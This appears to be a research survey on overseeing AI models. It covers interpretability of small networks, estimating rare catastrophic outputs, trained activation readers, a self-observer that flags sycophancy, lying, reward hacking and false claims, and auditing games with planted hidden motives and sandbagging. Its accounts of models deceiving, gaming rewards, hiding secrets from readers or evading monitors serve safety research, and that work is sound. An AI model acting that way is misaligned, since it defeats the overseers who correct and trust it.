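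The networks it has studied most find the position of the second-largest number in a list. They read the list one number at a time and keep a few running values, called the hidden state, which they update after each number:

h_{t+1} = ReLU(W·h_t + v·x_t)

Here x_t is the number the network has just read, W and v hold learned weights, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. After the last number, another matrix turns the hidden state into a score for each position, and the position with the highest score is the answer.

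The smallest of these networks to get a full walkthrough has 10 parameters and two hidden values. It reads a list of two numbers, so the "second-largest" is the smaller one. Its weights are close to those of a network that the researchers could write by hand and that is always right. Given the list (3, 5), the handmade network first stores (3, 0), the positive parts of 3 and −3. It then computes 5 − 3 in one slot and 3 − 5 in the other, which gives 2 and −2, and ReLU turns these into (2, 0). The final scores are 2 for the first position and −2 for the second, so the network correctly picks the 3.

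The trained one is wrong about once in 13,000 lists. For some inputs it weights the two numbers very slightly differently, by about one part in 2¹¹, and so misjudges lists whose numbers are almost equal. The researchers calculated the error rate from that discrepancy alone:

1 / (2π × 2¹¹) ≈ 1 / 13,000

This closely matched the rate they measured, and estimating it from random lists would have taken tens of thousands of them.

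They count this as full understanding under a test they call surprise accounting. Each time an explanation relies on a fact about the weights that could easily have been otherwise, it adds bits to the explanation's total. Checking the signs and rough sizes of the weights added 14 bits, four comparisons added 4, and the two near-equalities added about 22, for a total of about 40. An explanation is complete if its total, plus whatever remains surprising about the network's performance, is no more than the number of bits of selection that training applied to the weights. Here, training plausibly applied about 40 bits of selection, since it had to make those near-equalities hold.

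The next network has 32 parameters, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. Checking every case separately would already have taken too many bits, so the researchers used approximate symmetries in the weights to treat many cases together. They think they more or less understand the network, and their analysis let them hand-build a version that is 99.99% accurate.

They then put substantial effort into a network that has 432 parameters and 16 hidden values, takes lists of ten numbers, and is 95.3% accurate. They did not fully understand it, but they found some recognisable parts. One hidden value roughly tracks the largest number before the latest one, and another tracks how much the latest number raised the maximum. A third gives the gap between the maximum and the latest number. Two more give the same gap, but with one particular earlier number left out of the maximum.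 Leaving a number out is useful because the maximum changes only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest number.

That accounts for five of the 16 hidden values. Most of the other eleven are densely connected to one another and have no clear role. The researchers built a network by hand on the same idea that reached 99% accuracy, but it needed 22 hidden values, so the trained network must be using a more compressed method. They also could not turn their partial account into a good estimate of the network's accuracy.

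Predicting a model's accuracy from its weights is a demanding standard, and an overseer doesn't usually need to meet it. Christiano held that knowing what facts an agent knows takes less than fully understanding the agent. Claude, for example, identified the game from several Atari networks much larger than this one. But identifying the game does little to help predict what a network will do in a rare position, and rare behaviour is the most important thing for a safety audit to find.

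Casper, in *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, reports an earlier contest with the more modest aim of recovering the rule behind a network's training labels. Contestants found the rule for a small image classifier. For a one-layer transformer (the architecture behind language models) that sorted pairs of numbers into two categories, the winners explained how the network worked but never found the rule. That might satisfy an overseer, since what the network does matters more than what its trainers meant to teach it.

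The failure on the 432-parameter network is the Center's own result. Frontier models improved quickly during 2026, so one of them may yet explain that network. Even if one does, the difficulty still rose very steeply between 32 and 432 parameters.

### Estimates that don't rest on samples

The Alignment Research Center has a particular plan for making models safe in mind, which is why it judges explanations by whether they yield a number. Its *Competing with sampling* describes the plan roughly as follows. Developers build a detector that flags catastrophic outputs, perhaps by combining several strong models. They then search for inputs that set it off and train the model until the expected rate of alarms is very low.

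A model smarter than the detector could fool it. This is less of a worry in the easy case, because the overseer is stronger than the model it oversees. But a stronger overseer doesn't help with catastrophes that are too rare to appear in testing. If a failure occurs on one in a million inputs, a test on a million random inputs has about a 37% chance of missing it, and a widely used model will handle far more inputs than that.

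Knowledge of the model's structure can help. Suppose a catastrophe requires three conditions at once, each of which holds on one input in a million, and the overseer knows from the internals that they are independent. The probability is then

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

Measuring the three conditions separately takes around three million samples, while waiting to see the catastrophe itself would take about 10¹⁸. The first method needs so few samples entirely because the conditions are known to be independent. If the model contained a mechanism that made them occur together, the estimate would be badly wrong, so the overseer's account of the structure has to include any such mechanism.

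The matching sampling principle is the Center's conjecture that, for every architecture, some estimator can use a model's structure to estimate its average output at least as accurately as sampling does, in about the same time. If an overseer runs a model on 1/ε² random inputs and averages the outputs, the expected squared error is ε² times the variance of the output. The estimator must do at least as well when given the weights and an explanation of their structure that is no longer than the weights, up to a constant factor. In the general case the Center aims only to match sampling, but it expects such an estimator to do much better on networks with a lot of structure.

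The explanation could simply contain the answer. To prevent this, the Center requires the estimator to do well on average on questions drawn at random from a family of questions about the model.

The estimator must also be "mechanistic", a word the Center hasn't managed to define formally. Informally, it should never assume that unchecked inputs resemble checked ones. Suppose a model takes n-bit inputs, a crude analysis suggests an average output of zero, and the estimator then finds that the output is 1 on each of a hundred inputs. Sampling would suggest an average of 1, but the mechanistic estimate is 100/2ⁿ, which is nearly zero for large n, because the hundred results change the estimate only for the inputs that were checked.

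That looks unreasonable for an ordinary model but makes more sense for one that may behave differently on untested inputs, as a backdoored model does. If the output really is always 1, the Center believes there is a short reason for it, and the estimator should be able to use that reason once the explanation supplies it.

Such an explanation could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people. Only the estimating algorithm needs to be able to use it. Most interpretability work instead tries to give people a partial understanding.

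### What works on random weights

The principle has its clearest success on untrained networks. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, studied plain layered networks with random weights. Their method starts from the known distribution of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes it, without running any inputs through the network. It tracks the means, the correlations between pairs of values and, if necessary, more complicated statistics of the same kind, called cumulants.

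The method can provably reach a given small error about n times faster than sampling on networks n units wide with a fixed number of layers. In tests on networks 256 units wide, it was about a thousand times more efficient than sampling when the networks had two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times more efficient when they had four. When they had eight, the most detailed version of the method did worse than sampling.

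It was especially good at estimating the probability of rare events. With the compute needed to draw about 5,700 samples, it estimated probabilities near one in 570,000 with a typical error below 30%. Sampling with the same compute would almost always produce no such event, and so give an estimate of zero.

A network of that width with four hidden layers has 327,680 weights. So researchers can predict the average behaviour of a random network with hundreds of thousands of weights better than sampling can, but they can't yet match sampling on a trained network with 432. Size matters less here than training, which adjusts the weights to work together. In a random network, the small effects of individual weights largely average out, but an estimate that treats trained weights as random will miss how they work together.

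Wu and colleagues expect that analyzing trained networks, or networks chosen by an adversary, will probably require access to the process that produced them. A cryptographic argument in the personal account from the Alignment Research Center leads to the same conclusion. If obfuscation can make finished weights unreadable, no analysis of them will work in the worst case, but an observer could record each piece of structure as it forms during training. An overseer that collected every fact as the subject learned it would also have what the informed oversight problem requires.

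*Competing with sampling* suggests that building the explanation this way might take about as much compute as training itself. Doubling the compute would be well worth it if the method worked. But the overseer would have to be present from the start of training, so the method wouldn't help with a model that somebody else has already trained.

So far this is mostly a plan. By 2025, the Center had made progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer where only the final layer learns. On the general problem of finding structure and using it, the researcher who wrote the personal account concedes that there isn't "a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand".

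A large advantage in ability therefore doesn't guarantee that an overseer will understand its subject, though it remains unclear how often ordinary training produces networks like the bad cases. Nobody built a lock into the 432-parameter network, yet most of it remains unexplained. The right methods may not exist yet, or training may routinely produce computations with no description much simpler than the weights. Small trained networks are the easiest place to test these explanations, and the same researcher writes that continued failure on toy examples "will be a huge red flag".

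## Experiments on whether a stronger model reads internals better

The Alignment Research Center wants explanations that account for everything a network does. Training a model to read activations is much less ambitious. The reader learns from examples, so nobody has to understand the activations first, and this works up to a point on models with billions of parameters. If a strong overseer has an advantage, a stronger reader should get more out of the same activations. Most experiments so far have instead tested how well a model reads a copy of itself.

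### Where the right answers come from

Training a reader requires questions with known answers, but nobody can look at a set of activations and write down what they mean. Karvonen and colleagues got around this by starting from text. They ran the subject on a passage, such as a film review, and took activations from a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through the network. They gave the reader these activations and a question that the passage answers, such as whether the review is positive, but not the passage itself. Training adjusted a small set of extra weights to make the right answer more likely.

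Often the correct answer comes from the text itself. When the reader has to predict neighbouring words, it gets the activations of up to 20 consecutive tokens and produces up to 20 tokens from just before or after them. The two stretches never overlap, so it can't just repeat the words whose activations it has. Any text can be used for this task, so the supply of examples is almost unlimited. A training mixture of 400,000 examples, 60% of them from this task, did better on most tests than a mixture of the same size without it. Training takes little compute, about 10 hours on a single high-end chip for an 8-billion-parameter model and 90 hours for a 70-billion-parameter one.

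The experimenters trained subjects on invented biographies of 100 people to test whether a reader can report things that the text doesn't contain. They then ran each subject on a prompt that gave only a person's name, and they asked the reader for a detail such as that person's favourite food. The answer was in the subject's weights but not in the prompt, and the reader had never seen activations from the retrained subject. On the open models, the reader was right about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for a copy not trained as a reader.

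The reader built from Claude Haiku 3.5 scored 35% on the same test. Each reader was reading its own base model, so this result doesn't establish that stronger readers read better. Haiku may have stored the biographies in a more readable form, and its reader's training also differed in several details.

### GPT-4 on GPT-2

An older experiment did pair a strong model with a much weaker one. In 2023 OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe individual neurons in GPT-2, a model from 2019. The researchers gave GPT-4 text with the neuron's activation beside each token, and GPT-4 proposed what the neuron responds to. To score a description, they had a model use it to predict the neuron's activations on a piece of text, then compared the predictions with the real values.

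More capable explainers scored better on average, which is some evidence that strength helps. But most of the descriptions scored poorly, even though GPT-4 was far more capable than GPT-2. Many neurons probably have no short description in English. GPT-4 also had an easier job than a reader does. It could see the text and had to find a pattern in one number per token, while a reader gets thousands of numbers per token and no text.

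### A translator between two models

A reader model from a different family can't use the subject model's activations directly. The vectors may have the wrong length, and even when the lengths match, the two networks encode information differently. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* uses a small trained network, called an adapter, to translate between the two models.

In the main set-up, the adapter takes one activation, a list of 4,096 numbers, from Llama 3.1 8B. It spreads these numbers over eight vectors, and 64 learned queries then collect information from those eight. This produces 64 vectors of 2,560 numbers each, the length that the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model uses to represent a token. Qwen receives the activation as if it were 64 extra tokens in its prompt.

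Training has two stages. In the first, Qwen's weights stay fixed, and the adapter learns to pass on enough information for Qwen to reproduce the text that led to the activation. The texts are at most 64 tokens long. In the second, the adapter and a small set of added weights in Qwen train together on about 950,000 questions and answers about such texts.

The experimenters save the subject's activations beforehand, so the subject doesn't have to run while the reader trains. Training the 4-billion-parameter reader on a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model took less than half as much compute per pass through the data as training that Gemma model to read itself, and the reader was only slightly worse. An overseer with many subjects could also save a good deal of work by reusing a reader. When the experimenters kept a Qwen reader trained on Qwen's own activations and trained only a new adapter for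 Llama, it scored 0.346 for similarity of meaning, compared with 0.369 after full training on Llama.

### Twenty-three times the parameters

The same experiment gives the most direct evidence on whether a stronger model reads internals better. The subject, the layer and the training data stayed fixed while the Qwen reader grew from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The table shows two of the scores, alongside those of a Llama reader that used the same method on its own activations. Word overlap counts the words an answer shares with the reference answer, and similarity of meaning compares another model's representations of the words in the two answers.

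| Reader of Llama 3.1 8B | Word overlap | Similarity of meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 0.6 billion | 0.250 | 0.323 |
| Qwen, 4 billion | 0.284 | 0.369 |
| Qwen, 8 billion | 0.294 | 0.368 |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 0.309 | 0.388 |
| Llama, 8 billion, reading itself | 0.297 | 0.379 |

Scores rise with the reader's size, except on meaning, where the 8-billion-parameter reader scores 0.001 below the 4-billion one. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* describes the 8-billion reader as worse on every measure of its answers, but the paper's results show that it does better on the other three. The overall gain is modest. The largest reader has 23 times as many parameters as the smallest and scores 0.065 higher on meaning, and the 4-billion reader already achieves most of that increase. Size makes little difference on questions about broad categories, such as whether a text is positive, but helps more with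 specific facts and summaries.

The last row allows a rough comparison of strength with familiarity. Llama read itself better than a Qwen model of the same size read it, by 0.003 on word overlap and 0.011 on meaning. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen reader beat Llama at reading Llama, by 0.012 and 0.009. These differences are about as large as the margin of error that the paper gives for similar comparisons, so no single one is strong evidence. But they suggest that a moderately larger reader can make up for being less familiar with the model it reads.

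Model size could explain part of the general advantage of self-reading, because most of the self-readers were larger than the 4-billion-parameter Qwen reader they were compared with. When the subject was a Gemma model of the same size as the Qwen reader, neither reader was clearly better.

A self-reader's familiarity with its own activations may also help less here than it would elsewhere. Both kinds of reader receive the activation through a trained adapter, so the self-reader also has to learn a translation and can't simply read its own activation at the layer it came from. The exception was specific facts, on which Llama and the larger Gemma model kept a fairly consistent lead, perhaps because a small translation error distorts a name or a date more than a general topic.

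The main weakness of this test as evidence about the easy case is that the strongest reader has less than twice as many parameters as its subject. The paper lists training settings for a 32-billion-parameter reader, but its comparison of sizes includes no score for it. Another weakness is that the questions are about what a short text says, so an overseer could answer them by reading the text.

### Explaining one's own computation

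Li and colleagues' evidence for privileged access comes from *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), in which they trained models to explain parts of a network's internal workings. Some questions were about what a feature, or direction in the activations, stands for. Others were about the effect of activation patching, which replaces some activations with those from another input. They also found that a model can interpret a different model's activations, so a model's advantage in explaining itself is a matter of degree.

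The same question comes up for behaviour. According to *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), Binder and colleagues found in 2024 that models predict their own behaviour better than other models do, but Zeng and colleagues more recently found that training a model to predict itself doesn't always give it an advantage over other models. The 2026 paper makes practical use of privileged access by training a model to report its own misbehaviour.

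### An observer in the same weights

The subject is Qwen3.6-27B. The experimenters added an observer role to the usual system, user and assistant roles of a chat model. The observer answers questions about the assistant in the third person. It uses the assistant's weights with a small set of trained additions, so when it reads a conversation, it performs almost the same internal computation that produced the assistant's replies. The assistant never sees the observer's questions or answers.

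The first stage of training used about 45,000 examples, divided into predictions and explanations. For predictions, the experimenters sampled five replies to a prompt, and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote questions about what the replies had in common. The observer saw only the prompt and had to predict the answers. For explanations, the experimenters instructed the assistant to adopt a trait, such as talking like a pirate, and the observer had to answer questions about the reply without seeing the instruction. Throughout, extra training pushed the assistant's replies back towards the original model's.

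The second stage taught the observer to reason before answering. Many of its questions asked how often the assistant would show some behaviour if the prompt changed in a particular way. The experimenters ran the changed prompt ten times to find the true rate y, and rewarded the observer's estimate p with

1 − (p − y)²

If the behaviour appeared in two runs out of ten, an estimate of 30% scored about 0.99 and an estimate of 90% scored about 0.51. The observer did best by reporting its actual estimate, because a confident wrong answer lowered the score more than a less confident one.

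The training questions were mostly harmless. The five tests were about misbehaviour:

- **Sycophancy.** Does the assistant change its moral verdict on a story because the user has stated an opinion? There were 1,500 cases.
- **Lying under pressure.** Does the assistant give an answer that it doesn't believe when a chemistry or biology question comes with a dangerous purpose attached? The assistant rarely did this, so there were only 146 cases, half of them lies.
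- **Reward hacking.** Is the assistant about to cheat on a programming task whose tests no honest solution can pass? There were 40 cases.
- **False claims.** Did the assistant claim to be human, or to have run code that it never ran? There were 400 cases.
- **Value leakage.** Would a factual estimate shift if, for example, a high number triggered a donation to a bad cause? There were 262 cases.

The sycophancy test shows why a transcript may not be enough. In one case, the user presents a story whose writer asks whether it is wrong not to tip when collecting food, and adds that the writer is in the wrong. The assistant agrees, though it said the opposite in 14 of 15 samples that left out the user's opinion. An outside judge who sees only the agreement can't tell whether the assistant would have said the same thing without that opinion.

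Each method scored every case, and the paper summarises the scores with AUROC, the chance that a method scores a randomly chosen bad case higher than a randomly chosen good one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect.

| Method | What it works from | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Observer | Transcript, in the subject's weights | 0.907 |
| Assistant trained to be honest | Transcript, in the subject's weights | 0.864 |
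| GLM-5.3, a much larger model | Transcript | 0.828 |
| Activation oracle | Activations | 0.796 |
| Original assistant, simply asked | Transcript, in the subject's weights | 0.776 |
| Inkling-Small, trained on the observer's data | Transcript | 0.684 |
| Nemotron 3 Super, trained on the observer's data | Transcript | 0.647 |

The observer's lead came mainly from sycophancy and value leakage, the two tests that depend on what the assistant would have said in other circumstances. Its lead over honesty training is smaller than it appears in the table, because a special prompt raised the honest assistant's score to 0.884.

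An overseer with a copy of the subject can also answer such questions by removing the user's opinion and running the subject fifteen times, which is how the experimenters found the right answers. This needs no privileged access and very little compute. The observer is most useful when the overseer doesn't know which change to the prompt to try.

### What the larger models never saw

The models in the last two rows of the table received only transcripts, not the subject's activations, so their results can't show whether a strong outsider reads internals worse than the subject does. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* nonetheless treats these results as strong evidence that familiarity matters more than strength, because both models are larger than the subject and were trained on the same questions and answers as the observer.

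The comparison is also a weak test of strong outsiders reading transcripts. On the false claims, GLM-5.3 scored 0.995 without any special training, because a claim to be human is visible in the transcript. Inkling-Small, after training on the observer's data, scored at most 0.627 on the same cases, so something other than a lack of internals must have held it back, perhaps the training itself. On lying under pressure, one version of Inkling-Small scored 0.851, above the observer's 0.814. The paper also reports Inkling-Small's best average inconsistently, as 0.684 in the main text and 0.663 in the appendix. Nemotron is described as "larger", but it uses only about 12 billion of its 120 billion parameters for each token, fewer than the subject does.

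The gap between the observer and the activation oracle doesn't measure the effect of strength, because the oracle is also an adapted copy of Qwen3.6-27B. The oracle received activations from every layer but not the text, and it had trained on different data. On the assistant as it was after observer training, an oracle trained on the observer's data scored 0.817, compared with 0.849 for one trained with the usual recipe, so the observer's data doesn't explain its lead. On 489 multiple-choice questions about a reply that the assistant had not yet written, however, the oracle got 71% right, the observer 63% and GLM-5.3 48%. That task closely resembles part of the oracle's training, which may account for much of its lead there.

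For the scores so far, the experimenters made each model begin its answer immediately and read off the probability it assigned to each option. When the models instead reasoned first and then stated a probability, the observer, which shares the subject's weights, scored 0.823, and GLM-5.3, a strong model that saw only the transcript, scored 0.822. The observer was better on sycophancy and worse on lying under pressure. The experimenters suspect that most of the observer's drop from its immediate-answer score comes from the format, because a stated percentage is coarser than the probabilities inside the model.

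Training the observer had the side effect of making the assistant easier to monitor by every other method, which may matter more for an overseer than any of these comparisons. The score for asking the assistant what it had done rose from 0.776 to 0.892, and the activation oracle's score rose from 0.796 to 0.849. On sycophancy alone, the oracle's score rose from 0.638 to 0.829, while honesty training did not change it. This suggests that training can make a subject's activations more readable, although the experimenters can't rule out that the assistant's behaviour changed in ways that made it easier to judge. An alignment researcher had suggested years earlier that an overseer could send a model back for training until it was easier to read, and these results are a small sign that such training is possible.

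However, an observer that shares weights with its subject is hardly an independent overseer. If training gave the assistant bad aims, they might affect the observer too. The experimenters think this is plausible because training the observer clearly changed the assistant. They advise against using the observer's reports to train the assistant, which might then learn to evade it. None of their tests involved a subject with hidden aims, so nobody knows how the observer would do against one. A stronger model from outside would at least avoid the problem of shared weights.

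### Fluent answers with nothing behind them

A reader always produces an answer, and a wrong answer sounds the same as a right one. Such confabulation is worse for an overseer than no answer. In one example from *Universal Activation Verbalizer*, the text described Syria withdrawing its security forces from several places in Lebanon, but the reader's output described Lebanese forces moving into a refugee camp to keep out Palestinian refugees. The country and general subject were right, but the event was made up.

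That pattern is common. Two language models graded a sample of 50 answers to each kind of question, judging topic and details separately. On questions of fact, they passed 64% to 70% of the answers on topic but only 24% to 30% on detail. On summaries, they passed no more than 16% on topic and 6% on detail. An overseer could reasonably use such a reader to decide where to look, but shouldn't accept its account of what it found.

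A trained reader can also get some answers right by guessing. When the experimenters removed the adapter's output, leaving the reader with the question and no activations, it still did much better than an untrained model on questions about categories, because it had learned what the answers usually look like. Guessing this way helped much less on questions of fact. A fair test therefore needs to compare the reader with a version that gets no activations, to show how much of the score comes from the subject model.

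It isn't clear that a stronger reader would confabulate less. It should lose less information, but it is also better at filling gaps with something plausible. Rewarding readers for honest probabilities, as in the observer's second stage of training, may be an easier remedy.

### A blind spot for one word

A reader can also learn to miss exactly what an overseer needs to know. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) made their own version of the secret-word game. They trained copies of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to keep one of five words secret (leaf, moon, wave, flag or book). They then trained a separate reader on each copy's activations, and another on the original model's, using the same questions and answers every time.

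The reader that trained on the "leaf" model was much worse at reading that model than the other readers were, although one would expect it to be the best. In the clearest case, the subjects gave helpful hints and had trained only on the game. The reader that had trained on the original model then named the secret word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for readers that had trained on a model with a different secret and 35% for readers that had trained on a model with the same secret.

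The damage was specific to the word. A reader that had trained on the "leaf" model could still find "moon" in other subjects. When the experimenters made a subject with both secrets, the "leaf" reader mostly missed "leaf" and found "moon", and the "moon" reader did the reverse.

A probe could still identify the secret word from activations late in the reader's network, at a rate far above chance, while the reader answered with a different word, often confidently. The secret word became less accessible in the second half of the network, as the reader computed its answer. When the experimenters removed what training had added to six middle layers, the correct word became more likely again. So the reader represented the secret internally but had learned to leave it out of its answers.

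A plausible reason is that the secret was present in the activations throughout training but was never the answer to a question, so the reader could ignore it without getting answers wrong. If so, the same thing could happen with any trait that affects everything a subject does, including a pervasive hidden aim.

The finding comes from one model and five words. The differences between readers were also much smaller for subjects that had learned to refuse all questions about the secret, and every reader did worse on those subjects. Still, the finding suggests that more familiarity with a model doesn't always help in reading it. The best reader had trained on the ordinary version of the subject, from before it was given a secret, and further familiarity with the version that had the secret made the results worse. An overseer would do well to train its reader on an earlier version of the model,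 if it has one that it trusts, and to compare several readers with different training.

A stronger reader might have the same blind spot, because it came from what the reader was trained on rather than from a lack of ability. Bersia and Gaintseva didn't vary the size of the reader, so this is also untested.

### The missing experiment

Nobody in this line of work has trained readers of very different strength on the same data, using a fixed set of activations from one subject, and asked them the questions an overseer would ask. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* comes closest, but its largest reader is less than twice the size of its subject, and its questions cover only the content of short texts. The experiments with activation oracles use copies of the subject as readers, and the observer study gave its large outside models no activations.

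The experiment looks feasible with existing methods. Researchers could save the activations of the subject model, Qwen3.6-27B, on the five misbehaviour tests and build adapters that feed them to reader models from a single family, ranging from much smaller than the subject to many times its size. Every reader would train on the same questions and answers. A copy of the subject, trained the same way, would show how much familiarity with the activations helps a reader.

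Each reader would also need to be compared with a matching model that sees only the transcript. Stronger models are better at judging transcripts, and a reader can partly reconstruct the text from the activations, so a rising score alone wouldn't show that stronger models read internals better. If the gap between the readers with activations and the transcript-only models widened as both got stronger, the stronger readers would be better at reading the subject's internals. If the gap stayed the same, they would only be better at judging text, and an overseer might as well give them the transcript.

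## Audits of models with deliberately planted flaws

An overseer needs to know what a model is aiming at, which is harder to find out than the topic of a short text. Researchers use auditing games to test whether investigators can do this. One team trains a hidden aim or habit into a model. An investigator, either a person or another model, then studies the trained model and tries to identify the flaw without being told what it is. The team can score the answer because it knows what it planted.

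Audits of models with planted flaws are the closest thing to a controlled test of the easy case. The investigator is often a recent model questioning an older or smaller one, and it can ask whatever it likes. Researchers can also give the investigator tools that read or alter the other model's internals, then see whether it finds the flaw more often.

### One motive behind dozens of habits

Anthropic set up the best-known of these auditing games in March 2025. It used a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a single hidden motive and dozens of odd habits that followed from it, such as putting chocolate into every recipe and asking for tips. The motive was a kind of reward hacking, in which a model pursues whatever scored highly in training, whether or not people want it. To win, the investigator had to name the motive behind the habits, not just list them.

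Sheshadri and colleagues describe an auditing game in which three of four human teams found the motive planted in a model. The teams had different levels of access to the model, but four teams are too few to separate the effect of access from that of skill.

People can play a given game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* introduced AI agents that can play it any number of times from the same starting point. The investigating agent could chat with the subject, search its training data and use interpretability tools. It found the motive in 13% of attempts, and a common failure was to fix on an early idea. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%. For comparison, four independent attempts would include at least one success about as often:

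1 − 0.87⁴ ≈ 43%

Ten independent attempts would include at least one correct finding 75% of the time. An overseer with spare compute can therefore gain a lot by repeating the audit, if it can tell the correct finding from the wrong ones. Anthropic had also developed the agents on the same game it used to test them, which may have inflated the scores.

The interpretability tools and the search of the training data were both key to winning. But Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that the tools worked by helping the investigator trace the odd habits back to the data that caused them. An overseer may not have that data, and some bad aims may not come from any particular part of it.

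Anthropic therefore ran the game again without the training data, using a new kind of reader. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe how it works. They make two copies of the subject. One copy turns an activation h into a short text, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone, producing ĥ. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the average of

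‖h − ĥ‖²

Unlike other readers, this method doesn't need questions with known answers. The rebuilt activations captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals. The formula doesn't require the text to be true, and the text often gets the general theme right but the details wrong.

The investigator found the motive 12% to 15% of the time with this reader and less than 3% of the time without it, even with other interpretability tools. This is the clearest gain from using a model's internals in any of these audits, though the investigator still usually failed.

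### Fifty-six subjects and one investigator

Testing a method on a single subject can't show whether it works on other flaws, so Sheshadri and colleagues built *AuditBench*. They chose 14 behaviours and planted each one in two ways. Some models learned from 3,000 example conversations that showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Others learned from 40,000 invented documents about a fictional model that behaved that way, and then took on the fictional model's name. For each behaviour and planting method, they made two subjects with different training against confession. The milder training rewarded evasive answers, and the harsher training also penalised confessions. This gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 subjects.

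The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could write up to 25,000 tokens before it had to submit its ten guesses. It made 16 attempts on each subject with each set of tools, for a total of 896 attempts per set.

| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Success |
|---|---|
| A helper model writes many fragments of raw text for the subject to continue | 58.0% |
| A helper sets up many conversations in which the subject writes the user's message | 53.2% |
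| A helper writes many openings for the subject's own replies | 51.6% |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| The same three techniques, without the helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries of 50 earlier test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering, which pushes the subject's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The helper was another copy of Haiku 4.5.

### A frontier model against very small ones

The widest gap in ability between auditor and audited model is in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (Liu and Yang, 2026), where GPT-6 Astra audited models that predict death or disability after a stroke from 25 facts about the patient. These models ranged from logistic regression to neural networks with at most two layers of 32 units.

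Liu and Yang trained eight sound models and made three flawed copies of each. One copy understated the risk for a subgroup of patients, dividing their odds of a bad outcome by about 2.7. Another reversed a known risk factor by subtracting twice its contribution, so a factor that had raised the score by 0.5 now lowered it by 0.5. The third had a jump at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or number of hours since the stroke began.

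Astra couldn't see the models' weights. It wrote code that sent each model data on invented patients and got predictions back, and its instructions didn't mention planted flaws. It found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs. The three runs on each model always agreed, so a fairer count is 23 of 24 models.

A short program found all 24. Liu and Yang knew the three kinds of flaw when they wrote it, whereas Astra had to work out what to look for, which is the harder part of an audit. But ordinary queries would hit each subgroup many times, because each held between 6% and 13% of the patients. The same audit would probably miss a backdoor that responds to one input in a million.

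Astra also studied the two sound neural networks with access to their weights. Its written description then reproduced 95.1% of the variation in their outputs, compared with 94.7% when it could only query them. Nobody gave it the weights of a flawed network, so the study doesn't test whether weights help it find a flaw.

### Internals after free questioning

*AuditBench* gives less encouraging results for the use of internals than the Haiku game did. Sheshadri and colleagues tried five tools that read or altered activations, including the activation oracles from Karvonen and colleagues. After the milder training against confession, these tools raised the investigator's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for subjects that had learned their flaws from documents, but changed it by less than one point for subjects that had learned them from conversations. After the harsher training, the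 tools lowered the success rate by 3.5 points for subjects that had learned from documents and 3.8 points for the rest.

The four groups are the same size, so the average effect is about zero. Steering towards honesty lowers that average. The other four tools average about three points more than chat alone, which is still far less than the best prompting tools gained.

Some of the gain from internals may also come from helping the auditor ask better questions. One *AuditBench* model is sceptical of AI regulation whenever a conversation turns to specific laws. In the version that was easiest to audit, Haiku found this flaw in 1 of 16 attempts by chat, 8 with a sparse autoencoder (a tool that splits activations into features people can label) and 14 with activation oracles. The autoencoder's features concerned AI governance, so Haiku knew which topic to ask about. But with two of the prompting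 tools, which don't use the internals, Haiku found the same flaw in 15 of 16 attempts.

Another model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaves normally with everyone else. No internals tool helped find this flaw. But when Haiku had the model write the user's messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and Haiku found the flaw in 15 of 16 attempts on one version and 14 of 16 on another.

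*Pando* (2026), a set of test models, separates the two effects. The models explain their decisions truthfully, misleadingly or not at all, and *Pando* compares each internals method with a prompting method that has the same budget and the same record of questions and answers. When the explanations were truthful, prompting did at least as well as every internals method. Internals methods helped only when they isolated the features that the model's decision depended on.

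The benefit of internals tools also varies with the flaw. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), Google's Gemma 4 31B audited models with planted biases on clinical questions. Each use of an internals tool used up two of the auditor's turns. All three tools helped it find racial bias, but steering lowered its score on age bias by 0.21.

The Haiku game and *AuditBench* may have produced different results because their investigators had different tasks. An *AuditBench* investigator has to name a behaviour, which the subject will show to anyone who asks the right question. In the Haiku game, the investigator can see the habits and has to name the motive that connects them, which the subject never shows directly. If that explains the difference, internals are more useful for finding out why a model behaves as it does than for finding out what it does. An overseer worried about hidden aims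 has more need to know why, because a model waiting for an opportunity may not have behaved badly yet.

### Whether strength helps

*AuditBench* can't show whether a stronger investigator finds more, because Haiku 4.5 was the only investigator. In the study of clinical biases, the researchers compared several candidate auditors with GPT-5, but only on a small sample and to choose a less expensive one.

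Indirect evidence suggests that stronger auditors do better. Three of four human teams won the Haiku game, while single agents in 2025 won 13% of the time. Anthropic reported that the agents struggled in ways a person wouldn't, for example by losing track of a long investigation. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a similar game with ten models, some of which deliberately did badly on ability tests. It concludes that people were still better at detection than automated agents. But the people played in teams, and people and agents differ in more than ability. The agents in these comparisons are also much weaker than the models of late 2026.

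The nearest direct comparison involves faulty code instead of faulty models. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) describes what happened when a stronger model replaced an automated code auditor. Under the strict rule, which counts only the findings that an auditor grades as serious enough to block the code, the replacement did far worse. It caught 4 of 110 defects in eight readings, and the original caught 33. If any finding counts, the stronger model did better:

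| Auditor | Faulty code flagged | Correct code flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 34.5% | 19.3% |
| Stronger replacement | 59.1% | 34.0% |

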